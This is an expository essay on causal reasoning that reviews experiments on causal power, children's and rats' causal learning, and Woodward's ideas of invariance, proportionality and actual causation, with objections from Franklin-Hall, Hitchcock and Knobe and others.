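These findings are all consistent with causal power, but subjects who rate a cause on a scale may interpret the question in different ways. Liljeholm and Cheng (2007), in *When Is a Cause the "Same"?*, avoided this by asking whether a medicine caused headaches instead of how strongly it did. They showed 50 undergraduates the results of two studies of allergy medicines, including each patient's condition before and after treatment. Patients in one study took medicine A, and those in the other took both A and B. The students had to judge medicine B. If A seemed as strong alone as A and B did together, they should have concluded that B did nothing.

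For 25 students, the treatment's power was 0.75 in both studies, but the simple difference rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Eighteen of them said that medicine B did not cause headaches. For the other 25, the simple difference was 0.25 in both studies but the power changed, and only 5 said that medicine B did not cause headaches. Most students therefore expected a cause's power, not the simple difference, to stay the same in a new setting.

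In a second experiment, 30 students saw three studies of one medicine, each with 24 patients, and judged whether the medicine interacted with something that varied between the studies.

| Group | Patients with headaches before and after treatment | Simple difference | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant power | 16 to 22; 8 to 20; 0 to 18 | 0.25; 0.50; 0.75 | 0.75 in every study |
| Varying power | 0 to 6; 0 to 12; 0 to 18 | 0.25; 0.50; 0.75 | 0.25; 0.50; 0.75 |

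Since the differences were the same for both groups, students who relied on them should have given similar answers. But 13 of the 15 students who saw varying power said the medicine interacted with something, compared with 5 of the 15 who saw constant power.

Barberia, Baetu and colleagues (2014), in *When is a cause the "same"?*, found a weakness in this design. Because students saw each patient before and after treatment, they could ignore everyone who already had a headache. In the group with constant power, this leaves 8 patients in the first study, of whom 6 developed headaches, and 24 in the third, of whom 18 did. Both rates are 75 per cent, which a student can see without any notion of causal power. When Barberia and colleagues prevented this simplification, their subjects responded to changes in power, in the simple difference and in the rate of the effect when the cause was present.

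The objection shows that Liljeholm and Cheng's students may have reasoned well only because the design made it easy. It does not show that they reasoned badly, since ignoring patients who already have headaches is a good way to estimate causal power. In two other experiments, reported in *What Is Transferred in Causal Generalization Across Contexts?* (2018), subjects carried the simple difference, rather than causal power, from one setting to the next. The claim that people estimate causal power therefore has support in some tasks but is not true in general.

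More recent work from Cheng's side studies what people do when a cause does not work the same way everywhere. *Causal invariance guides inference of empirical integration rules* compares two possible answers in an experiment with 254 people. People might learn a rule for how the given causes combine and extend it to similar cases, or they might look for a new description of the causes under which each one works the same way across cases. *Nodes from Arrows* (2026) proposes that people do redescribe a cause when its effects vary. For example, someone who found that a medicine gave headaches in one clinic but not in another might start to think of the cause as taking the medicine on an empty stomach. An associative learner has no comparable reason to change its description of the cause.

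### Children and the gear toy

Causal power concerns a single link from cause to effect. In the late 1990s, Glymour and Cheng noted that almost nobody had studied whether people can learn a system with several links by combining observations with interventions. Computer scientists and philosophers already had theories of how to do this, so the experiments that followed are an example of theory guiding psychological research.

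Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour (2007), in *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions*, used a toy with a switch and two gears. When both gears were in place and the switch was on, both turned, and neither the timing nor any visible part showed what drove what. The switch might drive each gear separately, or it might drive one gear that then pushed the other. It was also possible that the gears turned only when both were present. One can find out by removing a gear and turning on the switch:

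| Structure | Does A turn without B? | Does B turn without A? |
|---|---|---|
| The switch drives both gears | Yes | Yes |
| The switch drives A, and A drives B | Yes | No |
| The switch drives B, and B drives A | No | Yes |
| The gears turn only together | No | No |

The test depends on what the researchers call the conditional intervention principle, under which X causes Y if changing X changes Y while the other causes of Y stay fixed. This is close to Woodward's definition of a direct cause. In two studies, preschool children used the results of such tests to tell the structures apart. They could also use their knowledge of the structure to predict what would happen when someone removed a gear. In a third study, children could produce the evidence they needed to learn how the toy worked just by playing with it.

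Associative accounts have trouble explaining these results. The two gears always turn together when both are in place, so a learner who only associates events that occur together would link A to B as strongly as B to A. Such a learner could associate "A is missing" with "B is still" after seeing the two together. But association less easily explains how children who knew only the structure could predict the test results.

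Older children do worse when they have to plan the tests themselves. McCormack and colleagues (2016), in *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure*, let children aged five to eight intervene freely on a three-part system whose structure was either a common cause or one of two chains. Children could not use their interventions to identify a chain correctly until the age of six or seven, and they chose more informative interventions as they got older. Lapidow and Walker, in *Does the intuitive scientist conduct informative experiments?*, gave four- to six-year-olds the simpler choice of which of two gears to remove, and reported an early ability to choose useful tests and learn from them. Children may understand what a test shows before they can design one.

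On The Brains Blog, Woodward also reports that children seem to go through a stage at which they learn from their own interventions and those of other people, but cannot combine this with what they learn from events that involve no agent. Adults can combine the two. He thinks this bears on theories such as those of Menzies and Price, who define causes in terms of human action. Such theories may describe the concept children start with better than the one adults have.

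### Rats that press a lever

Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal reasoning in rats*, tested whether rats distinguish observing from intervening. The rats learned that a light was followed sometimes by a tone and sometimes by food. The light was thus like air pressure, which both moves a barometer's needle and brings a storm. In the test, some rats pressed a new lever that sounded the tone, while others heard the tone without doing anything. The experimenters counted how often each rat poked its nose into the food trough.

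If rats only associate events, the tone should remind them of the light, and the light of food, regardless of what produced the tone. A rat that reasons causally should expect food when it hears the tone, because the light probably caused it, but not when it has made the tone itself. In the first experiment, which used 32 rats, those that made the tone searched for food less often than those that only heard it. When a noise had come directly with food in training, rats searched as often whether or not they had produced the noise themselves. Making the tone also did not reduce searching when the tone had been a cause of the light and the light had been followed by food. Blaisdell and colleagues concluded that existing associative theories could not explain these results.

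Dominic Dwyer, John Starns and Robert Honey offered a simpler explanation in 2009. A rat cannot press a lever with its nose in the trough, so the lever may just have distracted the rats from checking for food. A strong expectation of food would overcome this distraction more easily than a weak one. That could explain the results with the noise, which had come directly with food. It could also explain the results with the chain if rats form a stronger association from the tone to the light when the tone comes first.

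Leising, Wong and colleagues, in *The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats*, had already reported that rats stopped expecting food when their own action produced the tone, but not when another event came before it. This supports the idea that rats treat their actions differently from things they observe. But Dwyer and his colleagues would predict the same result, because another sound, unlike the rat's own action, does not keep it away from the trough.

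Bowers and Timberlake (2018) ask the more basic question of whether pressing the lever was an intervention at all. They complain that the 2006 study treated the lever press as one more possible cause of the tone, whereas an ideal intervention in Woodward's sense replaces whatever normally determines the tone. Savanah's *Can Rats Reason?* reviews this work and four other kinds of evidence, and concludes that rats' behaviour need not be a sign of rationality. The experiments leave open whether rats distinguish causes from correlates, but they show how one could test this without using words.

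Woodward cares about the answer because association alone is not enough for planning. A rat that only associates the tone with food would keep pressing the lever to get food, just as the fisherman wedges his barometer to prevent a storm.

### From how people reason to how they should

In Liljeholm and Cheng's second experiment, 10 of the 15 students who saw constant power said that the medicine did not interact with anything, although it added 25 percentage points in one study and 75 in another. Statisticians usually say that two causes interact when their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects, and by that definition the medicine did interact with something. In his reply to Cheng, Woodward agrees with the students and argues that the statistical definition is the wrong one for outcomes that either happen or don't.

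Woodward justifies a pattern of reasoning only by the goals it serves. He therefore does not infer what people ought to do from what they do, though the argument can look like that inference, which philosophers often call the naturalistic fallacy. Many gamblers expect tails after a run of heads, but that does not make tails a good bet. In the medicine case, the goal is to use what we learn from one group of patients to predict what will happen to another. Provided that the medicine and the other causes work independently, predictions based on power will be right and predictions based on the simple difference will be wrong. The derivation of power does not rely on anybody's judgments, so it would be just as good if all 15 students had disagreed with it. Their answers only gave theorists a reason to look at the statistical definition again.

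If people transfer the simple difference, as the 2018 experiments suggest, they reason worse than Cheng thought, but the case for using power is as strong as before. *What Is Transferred in Causal Generalization Across Contexts?* accordingly calls its subjects' transfers irrational.

A subtler worry is that norms drawn from behaviour cannot be used to judge it. If theorists keep adjusting their norms until people's judgments come out right, no judgment will ever count as a mistake. Causal power avoids this problem, because a common judgment is wrong by its standard. Subjects often give some credit to a cause that makes no difference, and more credit when the effect is frequent. For example, they may think a useless pill works because most patients who take it recover, though patients recover just as often without it. When an effect is equally frequent with and without the cause, and its rate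 is below 100 per cent, the cause's power to produce it is zero, however high the rate is.

The worry applies more strongly to how Cheng's supporters treat such errors. Buehner and colleagues attribute them to subjects misperceiving the data, or to the experimental procedure, not to how people infer causes. They may be right, and they ran experiments to check. But if psychologists explained every unwelcome result this way, no result could count against the claim that people estimate causal power. Barberia and colleagues' findings are harder to dismiss because they came from changing the procedure to remove a flaw.

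Woodward says the assumption that people are largely rational connects descriptive and normative theories. It would be circular to support this assumption by showing that people conform to a norm, and then support the norm by showing that people conform to it. To avoid this, we need cases where we can check people's success without relying on the norm. The gear toy experiment is one such case, because the experimenters built the toy and knew which gear drove which.

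Evidence of this kind mostly concerns simple systems that respond immediately. People have done much worse where results are slow and variable. Physicians bled their patients for some two thousand years, and many were sure it worked. It seems fair to assume that people are good at learning how toys and tools work, but not that they are good at learning which treatments cure disease.

How much this matters depends on how Woodward uses the assumption. As a reason to look for a justification, it only has to be true often enough to make the search worthwhile, and the history of causal power suggests that it is. It would be much weaker as evidence for a norm that nobody has justified in any other way.

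## Why some causal relationships are more useful than others

The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society in which people beat and mistreat red-haired children, who end up with lower IQs than other children. Genes for red hair affect IQ in that society, because a child with a different hair colour would have escaped the beatings. In the real world, people with a mutated form of another gene have an abnormally small cortex, the brain's outer layer, and a severe intellectual disability. IQ depends on a gene in both cases, but the difference between them matters to anyone who wants to help the children. Treating the red-haired children decently would break the link between their genes and their IQ, while no change in how people treat children with the mutation seems likely to prevent the disability.

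In *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, Woodward compares the two genes and explains the difference by how easily changes in the surroundings would disrupt each relationship. He calls this feature invariance. In other work he discusses a second feature that makes some causal claims more useful than others. He calls it proportionality, meaning how well the description of the cause fits the differences that matter to the effect.

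### Two kinds of invariance

Woodward distinguishes two kinds of invariance. A relationship may continue to hold when the cause changes, or when background conditions change, meaning conditions other than the cause and the effect.

Suppose every extra 100 grams hung on a spring stretches it by another centimetre. This relationship holds under many interventions on the weight, but only up to a limit, because a heavy enough weight permanently deforms the spring. A relationship must hold under at least some interventions on the cause to be causal. The correlation between a barometer's needle and the weather is not causal, because it fails under any intervention on the needle.

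The spring also stretches by the same amount in another room or on another day, though not in a furnace. This is invariance under changes in the background. Woodward calls a causal relationship insensitive if it would still hold under modest changes in the background, and sensitive if it would not.

A sensitive relationship may have had no exceptions so far because the conditions it needs have never changed. By contrast, the second law of thermodynamics allows exceptions, but it would hold for almost any starting arrangement of the molecules in a gas. Philosophers call a generalisation projectable if we can extend it from known cases to new ones. According to the Brains Blog post *Invariance*, this notion is too vague, because it covers both generalisations that will hold only if circumstances stay as they are and those that will hold when circumstances change. People who intend to change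 something need the latter.

### A letter that causes deaths

Woodward took the idea of sensitivity from Lewis, who illustrated it with a letter of recommendation. Lewis writes a strong letter, and a candidate gets a job she would not otherwise have got. The person who would have had that job takes another one, displacing someone else, and so on. As a result, many people marry different partners and have children who would otherwise never have existed. Those children eventually die, and on Lewis's theory the letter is a cause of their deaths. Woodward reports that every audience laughed when he presented this claim, whereas nobody laughs at the claim that shooting a man through the heart at close range caused his death.

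Two counterfactuals are relevant here. The first is that if the cause occurred, the effect would occur, and the second is that if the cause did not occur, the effect would not. A person who will exist, and die, because of the letter would almost certainly never have been born without it, so the second counterfactual would still hold under most changes in the background. But a small change could make the first false. If her great-grandfather had left a certain bar a little earlier, he would not have met her great-grandmother, and she would not have existed even though Lewis wrote the letter. In the shooting case, the first counterfactual would hold in almost any ordinary circumstances. Woodward concludes that people's reactions to a causal claim depend mainly on how robust the first counterfactual is.

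The goal of control only partly supports this emphasis. Producing an effect requires the first counterfactual to be robust, but preventing it requires the second to be. Most people who carry the tuberculosis bacterium never fall ill, because the disease also depends on their immune system and many other factors. But nobody gets tuberculosis without the bacterium. Infection is therefore a sensitive cause of the disease by Woodward's main test, but preventing infection is still an excellent way to prevent the disease.

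Whichever counterfactual people need, they benefit when it is robust, because they know only part of the circumstances in which they act. They can rely on an insensitive relationship without checking the background conditions, and can apply what they learned in one place elsewhere. To use a sensitive relationship, they have to know which conditions it depends on and make sure those conditions are present. That is why nobody could use a letter of recommendation to bring about a particular birth three generations later.

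A being without these limits would not need to care about invariance. Woodward imagines a "Laplacean intelligence", named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which knows all the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe and can calculate without limit. Before throwing a stone at a bottle, it could work out whether the bottle would break in those exact circumstances, including the wind and the thickness of the glass. It would have little use for knowing that a well-aimed stone breaks a bottle in most conditions. We need this rougher information because our causal claims leave out most of the factors that affect the outcome. Our preference for invariant relationships makes sense because of our ignorance, but how invariant a relationship is does not depend on what anyone knows.

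### Which changes count

All everyday causal relationships would fail under some change. A steel plate in front of the bottle would stop Suzy's stone, but we don't call her throw a sensitive cause of the shattering for that reason. Woodward therefore gives less weight to far-fetched changes. He suggests that people find rare changes more far-fetched than common ones, and that they see adding something to a situation as a larger change than removing something already there. Suppose Billy has promised to throw a stone at the bottle if Suzy scratches her nose, and she does. Her scratching causes the bottle to break, but the relationship seems sensitive because it would not hold without the promise.

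Specialists have their own standards for which changes a generalisation should hold under. Economists are not troubled that brain surgery on consumers would disrupt many economic generalisations, but they care a great deal if a generalisation fails when relative costs change or when people acquire new information.

Judgments of sensitivity therefore depend partly on human interests, which may seem to make them subjective. Woodward replies that people who disagree about whether a change is far-fetched can still agree about whether the relationship would still hold if it happened. The functional approach also suggests that the changes that ought to count are those that people relying on the relationship are likely to encounter. For example, a spring balance is a dependable way for a grocer to weigh apples, even though it would be useless to an astronaut in orbit.

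### Double prevention

In another of Hall's stories, Suzy is flying a plane to bomb a target. An enemy pilot would shoot her down, but Billy shoots down the enemy pilot first, and Suzy bombs the target. This is double prevention, in which one event prevents a second that would have prevented a third. The bombing depends on what Billy did, but no continuous process connects the two, and he may have been hundreds of miles away. Counterfactual theories imply that Billy's action caused the bombing, process theories imply that it did not, and many people see some truth in both answers. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall concluded that we have two concepts of causation, dependence and production, and that Billy's action is a cause only in the sense of dependence.

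Woodward thinks we have one concept of causation, and asks how stable the bombing's dependence on Billy's action is. Billy's action would not have led to the bombing if Suzy had changed her mind or if a second enemy fighter had appeared. The bombing would have happened without Billy if the enemy pilot had decided not to attack. Woodward suggests that people give particular weight to changes in human decisions, and this story involves several. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed that people would more readily call Billy's action a cause if pre-programmed drones replaced Suzy and the enemy pilot. Woodward thinks this is probably correct but cites no experiment.

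Double prevention can also be very dependable. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* makes lactose-digesting enzymes only when lactose is present. Without lactose, a repressor protein blocks the genes for the enzymes. Lactose inactivates the repressor, so it prevents something that would have prevented the enzymes from being made. Natural selection produced this mechanism, which works across the conditions the bacteria usually meet. Genetics textbooks describe lactose as controlling the enzymes, and this description seems to be uncontroversial.

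This difference in stability matters in practice, whether or not double prevention is "really" causation. A biologist can switch on the enzymes in almost any healthy culture by adding lactose, but a commander who sends Billy to protect Suzy can be much less sure that she will bomb the target.

Causal claims about absences also vary in how much they depend on circumstances. Lack of oxygen kills people in nearly all circumstances. A doctor's failure to give a medicine kills a patient only if the patient has a lethal disease and nobody else steps in. Someone may starve because you did not send ten dollars to a famine charity, but this would also depend on how much aid a dictator stole and whether war had closed the roads. Woodward suggests that people accept the claim about oxygen most readily and the one about the charity least readily because of these differences in sensitivity. He allows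 that moral expectations also affect such judgments. We can't separate the two influences using his examples, since we also expect more of the doctor than of the donor.

### Experiments on double prevention

In *Causal–explanatory pluralism* (2010), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo tested how people judge double prevention. In the first experiment, 64 people each read one of two stories. In one, Alice throws a juggling ball towards the "on" button of a stereo. Bob starts to pull out the power cord, which would keep the music from playing, but Carol steps on the cord and stops him. The ball hits the button and the music starts. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how appropriate it was to say that each person caused the music to start.

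Participants gave Alice and Carol similar ratings when both acted deliberately, but rated Carol clearly lower than Alice when both acted by accident. Carol prevented a prevention in both versions, so double prevention alone does not explain her lower rating, though only 16 people read each version.

Woodward's idea of stability can explain this result. If Carol wants the music to play and her foot misses the cord, she can try again or stop Bob in some other way. If she only stumbles onto the cord, a slightly different stumble would have missed it. Lombrozo illustrates the contrast with an example from the philosopher William James. Romeo finds a way over a wall that separates him from Juliet, whereas iron filings stay pressed against a card between them and a magnet.

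A second experiment, with 239 people, tested whether wanting the outcome was enough to raise Carol's rating. In one version, Alice and Carol both wanted the music to start, but the thought of acting made them so nervous that Alice lost control of the ball and Carol lost her balance and landed on the cord. The average rating for Carol and her counterpart in the other story, about an order for office pens, was 4.59 when the characters acted normally and 3.88 in this version. The average for Alice and her counterpart fell only from 4.94 to 4.75. This suggests that an intention raises the rating only if it guides the action. However, the gap between the two causes widened only in the office pens story. In the juggling story it was about 0.6 in both versions.

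Lombrozo also gave 192 people stories without human action, partly to exclude judgments of blame. In one story, a chemical in a shrimp's food makes its skin reflect ultraviolet light. A second chemical would prevent this, but a third, the double preventer, blocks the second. Some participants also read that shrimp had evolved to eat the foods containing the first and third chemicals because reflecting the light helps to regulate their temperature. Across the stories, participants rated the double preventer higher when it served a function than when its effect was incidental. Ratings of the first cause did not rise in this way but remained higher than those of the double preventer. This fits the idea of stability, because evolved and designed mechanisms usually work in a range of conditions, although they cannot adapt to surprises as a person can.

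Lombrozo hypothesized that people use different standards for causes when they think about purposes than when they think about mechanisms. Citing Woodward's work on sensitivity, she then proposed that both standards might help people identify dependence that they can "export" to other situations. She did not measure or vary stability directly.

*Revisiting Causal Pluralism* (2024) disputes her interpretation based on two further experiments, with 400 and 450 people. Both the double preventer and the person who started the process received higher ratings when they acted deliberately. Participants also seemed to think of the double preventer's link to the outcome as a process. The higher ratings for both people fit Woodward's account, since a deliberate throw hits a button more reliably than an accidental one. The other finding is harder for him to explain, because it suggests that people do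 not see double prevention as dependence without a connecting process.

### Varying only stability

Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, varied the stability of a causal relationship while keeping its average strength the same. They asked 182 people to play scientists on a fictional planet. In one story, the scientists investigate whether eating yona plants gives lizard-like animals sore antennas. A first experiment suggests that it does. In a larger second experiment, assistants accidentally give half the animals salty water and the other half fresh water, so the scientists look at the two groups separately.

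| Relationship | Increase in sore antennas in one group | Increase in the other group | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 36 points | 38 points | 37 points |
| Unstable | 83 points | 1 point | 42 points |

Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that eating yonas causes sore antennas. They agreed much less when the relationship was unstable, even though it was no weaker on average. This was true for claims about the whole species and about a single animal, and for explanations as well as causal claims.

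The unstable relationship held for only half of the animals, so participants may have rated it lower for that reason, not because it was unstable. Vasilyeva and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 393 people by setting the share of animals living in the condition where the relationship held at 30, 50 or 70 per cent. The share made no reliable difference to the ratings, and participants still rated the unstable relationships lower than the stable ones.

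A third experiment used a realistic medical report of a trial in which people who took folate, a B vitamin, for a year had bones twice as dense as those of a control group. In the stable version, bone density doubled whichever variant of a certain gene people carried. In the unstable version, folate helped only carriers of variant A, who made up half of the group, so their bones must have become about three times as dense for the average to double. Of the 201 participants, those who read the unstable version were less willing to agree that folate increases bone density and less likely to consider taking it, but they were about as interested as the others in a free brochure and in joining a trial. The researchers had excluded another 119 people who failed a memory check, which makes it less certain that the results apply to people in general.

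The answers about taking folate help rule out the explanation that participants were only criticising a speaker for leaving out relevant information, because deciding whether to take a vitamin doesn't involve judging what anyone has said.

But the same answers raise a problem for the functional rationale. Participants did not know which variant they carried, so they could expect the same average benefit in both versions, and it is not obvious what they gained by preferring the stable relationship. They may have disliked the risk of getting no benefit. Or they may have had a general preference for stable relationships, which usually helps people who will meet new circumstances but did not help here. The experiments give good evidence that people care about stability, but to test whether this makes people more successful, researchers would have to let participants use what they had learned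 in new conditions and compare the results.

This preference may develop during childhood. In *It Depends*, Vasilyeva, Murphy and colleagues studied 141 children aged four to seven and reported that the children's reliance on stability when explaining events and choosing interventions changed with age.

People can also deal with an unstable relationship by describing it more precisely, much as *Nodes from Arrows* proposes. "Yonas cause sore antennas in animals that drink salty water" covers fewer animals than "yonas cause sore antennas", but anyone who knows it can predict when the effect will occur. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, argue that philosophers have used "stability" for two different virtues. A generalisation has breadth if it holds in many circumstances, and it gives guidance if it helps people judge whether the relationship will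 hold in a particular case. People can often act on a broad generalisation without checking the circumstances, whereas a guiding one helps them know what to check.

### Yablo's pigeon

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things of any shade and at nothing else. Somebody shows it a scarlet card, and it pecks. We could say that the card's being scarlet caused the peck, or that its being red did. Red seems the better choice, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too. Yablo called a cause proportional to its effect if it is specific enough to bring the effect about but includes no unnecessary detail.

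Woodward treats proportionality as an ideal that causal claims can meet to different degrees. A claim should give accurate information about the conditions under which each alternative state of the effect would occur, and it should not distinguish between states of the cause that make no difference to the effect. If a pigeon pecks at any red card, a claim that contrasts scarlet cards with all others fails the first requirement, since the pigeon also pecks at crimson. A claim that lists every shade separately fails the second.

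Suppose a trainer has 100 cards, of which 10 are scarlet, 30 are other shades of red, 20 are orange and 40 are blue.

| Category | Pecks at cards in the category | Pecks at the other cards | Difference in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | 10 of 10 | 30 of 90 | 0.67 |
| Red | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 1 |
| Warm colours (red or orange) | 40 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 0.67 |

Suppose a pigeon has been trained to peck at red cards and no others. If the trainer thinks the cause is scarlet, she may try to stop the pecking by replacing a scarlet card with a crimson one, but the pigeon will keep pecking. If she thinks any warm colour is the cause, she may show the pigeon an orange card to make it peck, and it won't. She avoids both mistakes if she identifies the cause as red. Woodward values proportionality because a well-fitting description of the cause gives people the information they need to control the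 effect.

Some evidence suggests that people look for such descriptions. In 2000 Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng reported experiments in which people learned which substances made plants bloom. The substances differed in colour and shape, and participants could group them more or less broadly. They tended to choose the grouping with the largest difference in blooming rates. For the pigeon's cards, the equivalent grouping would be red.

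Later experiments are less favourable. In 2017 Christos Bechlivanidis and colleagues reported that people preferred explanations with concrete detail to more abstract ones, and often did not penalise details that made no causal difference. This counts against the claim that people generally prefer proportional descriptions. Thomas Blanchard, Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo have since found that people are willing to call both a general property and its more specific form causes of the same effect. Woodward can accept this finding, since he does not say that a cause has to be proportional. Hall calls the hypotheses about proportionality in *Causation with a Human Face* "largely empirically untested", and the evidence that people care about stability is much stronger.

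Some philosophers, such as Thomas Bontly in 2005, have argued that proportionality is only a matter of pragmatics, meaning the conventions of conversation. On this view, saying that the card's being scarlet caused the peck is true but misleading, because listeners expect speakers to mention only relevant details and so infer that the exact shade mattered. "Some of the guests have left" is misleading in the same way when all of them have.

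Woodward justifies proportionality by what it does for people who use causal information, so he does not need to claim that the statement is false. A listener who wrongly concludes that the pigeon would ignore crimson cards is worse off than one who knows that it responds to red. A trainer who records its behaviour under "scarlet" and "not scarlet" is also worse off, even if she never discusses the pigeon with anybody. Conventions of conversation may explain why the statement sounds odd, but not why she would do better to change her records.

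### Choosing the variables

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality does not even favour red over scarlet. The scarlet claim fails only if we contrast scarlet with every other colour. If we use a variable with just two values, scarlet and cyan (a greenish blue), the pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan. Each value of the cause then corresponds to one value of the effect, so the claim satisfies Woodward's definition. Interventionists accept anything with at least two possible values as a variable, so they cannot easily rule this one out. Franklin-Hall adds that we can find such a variable for any event by taking exactly what happened as one value and any precise alternative that would have led to a different outcome as the other.

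Requiring the variable to cover all the possibilities would favour explanations that scientists do not give. The requirement favours "red or not red", which covers every colour, over "scarlet or cyan", which leaves most of them out. But suppose the pigeon would also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum. A variable with the values "red card, food, tickling or stimulation" and "none of these" covers still more possibilities, so the requirement favours it over red. Similarly, an ecologist who blames a shortage of rabbits on a growing fox population would have to say instead that the cause was foxes, hunters, influenza, a flood, an earthquake or anything else that could have reduced the number of rabbits.

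Franklin-Hall then argues that stability does not solve the problem. The long list needs more background conditions than "red" does, such as light for the card and moving air for the smell of food, so the best explanation might seem to be a compromise between covering more possibilities and being more stable. But we can add each background condition to the corresponding item, as in "a red card in good light, or food in moving air". The resulting variable meets all three standards perfectly, yet it tells us little more than that the circumstances were of a kind that makes the pigeon peck. She compares such explanations with Molière's joke about a doctor who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

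She concludes that interventionists need a further restriction on variables. They could allow only properties that are natural in some metaphysical sense, but this would fit badly with Woodward's wish to avoid metaphysical commitments. Or they could appeal to human interests or abilities, as John Campbell does in preferring variables that we can actually manipulate.

The objection seems to defeat any attempt to identify the best description from the pattern of dependence alone. But a functional theorist can also ask what people could do with each description. If the trainer knows only about scarlet and cyan, she can't predict what the pigeon will do when it sees crimson or green. If she knows only that the cause was one of the items on the long list, she doesn't know whether to remove a card or a bowl of food to stop the pecking. Knowing that the pigeon pecked because the card was red helps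 her with both. Thomas Blanchard made a similar reply to Franklin-Hall in 2020, arguing that moderately abstract explanations are best at identifying interventions that would have changed the outcome.

Franklin-Hall wants to know why some high-level explanations are better as explanations, not just more practical, so she could object that this reply changes the question. Woodward would have to answer that explanations are good because they show what would have changed the outcome, as he says elsewhere, and that she has not named another goal that explanations should serve. A drawback of this answer is that the best description then depends on what people know and can do. For example, a trainer who had only scarlet and cyan cards would lose nothing by thinking in terms of scarlet and cyan until she got a crimson card.

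## What the concept of an actual cause is for

To say that Suzy's stone broke the bottle and Billy's did not is to make a judgment of actual causation, which Woodward will find harder than any other to justify by its usefulness. Someone who wants to save the bottle has to stop both stones, whichever would arrive first, because either would break it. If causal thinking is for control, the distinction between Suzy's stone and Billy's seems useless.

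Woodward could answer that his approach mainly concerns type-level claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer", for which control is plainly a goal. But people also ask what caused particular crashes, fires and deaths, and philosophers have built elaborate definitions to match their answers. Gunnar Björnsson complains that the growing complexity of counterfactual theories makes it hard to see why the concept is so central to our thinking.

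### Predictions and choices

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, ask what purpose the concept serves. In their example, Assassin poisons Victim's drink while Backup stands ready to do it if Assassin fails. Equations can state what they call the story's causal structure, meaning what depends on what in it. Anyone who knows this structure can work out what will happen, what interfering would change and what would have happened otherwise, without also judging that Assassin killed Victim and Backup did not.

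Rational choice does not require judging what the actual cause is either, as Hitchcock argued in *Actual Causation: What's the Use?* (2017). Suppose that Suzy wants a window broken, does not care how, and knows that Billy will throw if she doesn't. The window will break whether or not she throws, so she has no reason to prefer either option. She can work this out without asking whether her throw would be the actual cause. In an interview with 3:16, *causation probability and philosophy*, Hitchcock adds that David Lewis never used his theory of causation in his causal theory of rational choice.

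### Choosing what to change

Hitchcock and Knobe's own answer begins with a student who fails a test. She would have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before. Both may be true, but only the second is worth her attention. In their view, the causal structure shows everything someone could change to alter an outcome, and judgments of actual causation pick out the few things someone should change.

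Hitchcock and Knobe propose that people identify actual causes by looking for what was abnormal. An event may be abnormal because it is rare, because it breaks a moral or institutional rule, or because a machine or organism is not working as it should. They think people combine these considerations into one overall sense of how normal something is. When something abnormal happens, people imagine a more normal event in its place, and if the outcome would then have been different, they call the abnormal event a cause.

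Earlier work on "if only" thoughts supports the part about imagination. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people a story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a lorry runs a red light and hits his car. Readers told that he had left work early tended to think "if only he had left at his regular time", while those told that he had taken a scenic route tended to wish he had taken his usual one.

Hitchcock and Knobe start from the experiment about the receptionist's pens, in which Professor Smith and the administrative assistant both took pens but only Smith broke a rule by doing so. Smith is also to blame for the shortage, so people might have called him the cause only because they blamed him. To separate the effect of norm violation from that of blame, Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people stories in which something violates a norm but nobody deserves blame. In one, a doctor ignores a hospital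 policy and approves a risky drug, a pharmacist approves it as usual, and the patient recovers. In the other, a machine short-circuits because a red wire and a black wire touch the battery together, although only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Each person rated one causal claim per story from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

| Story | Mean rating for the abnormal factor | Mean rating for the normal factor |
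|---|---|---|
| Pens | Professor Smith: 5.2 | Assistant: 2.8 |
| Drug | Doctor: 3.9 | Pharmacist: 2.5 |
| Short circuit | Red wire: 4.9 | Black wire: 2.7 |

The gap remained even though a wire cannot be blamed and a recovery is nothing to blame anyone for. It was smaller in the drug story, where the doctor's rating was just below the neutral 4. Hitchcock and Knobe report the same pattern among 327 subjects who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy. They print the same two averages, 5.3 and 3.5, for both stories, but these do not fit the statistical test for the drug story, so there is probably a misprint.

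They then argue that favouring the abnormal factor is useful, but for a different reason with each kind of norm. Suppose a journal sends a paper to a reviewer who rejects anything with more than three uses of "and" on a page. The author could have avoided rejection by using "and" less or by getting a different reviewer, but only the second will help with later papers, since such reviewers are rare. With moral rules, changing the abnormal factor avoids doing harm elsewhere. Keeping the professor from taking pens solves the receptionist's problem without depriving the assistant, who is entitled to them.

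The example for proper functioning is a factory where Lauren has the job of oiling a machine and Jane does not. Lauren forgets, and the machine breaks down. On a scale from 0 to 6, subjects rated the claim that Lauren caused the breakdown 3.34 on average, and the claim that Jane did 0.37. Having Jane oil the machine would also have prevented the breakdown, but it might have taken her away from other work the factory depends on.

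Hitchcock and Knobe argue that using a concept of actual cause with these criteria is justified because the criteria generally lead people to good targets for intervention. They do not define an actual cause as a good target, and they do not claim that people have the concept because it leads them to such targets.

The argument is persuasive for pens and wires, where the outcome needed both factors and people single out one. Suzy and Billy present a different problem. For cases like theirs, Hitchcock and Knobe suggest replacing the abnormal features of a situation with normal ones and asking what would then make a difference. If Backup is removed, for example, Victim's death depends on Assassin. But Enno Fischer points out in *Actual Causation and the Challenge of Purpose* (2023) that this method does not distinguish between the two stone-throwers. Normally nobody throws stones at the bottle,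 so against that background Billy's throw would make as much difference as Suzy's.

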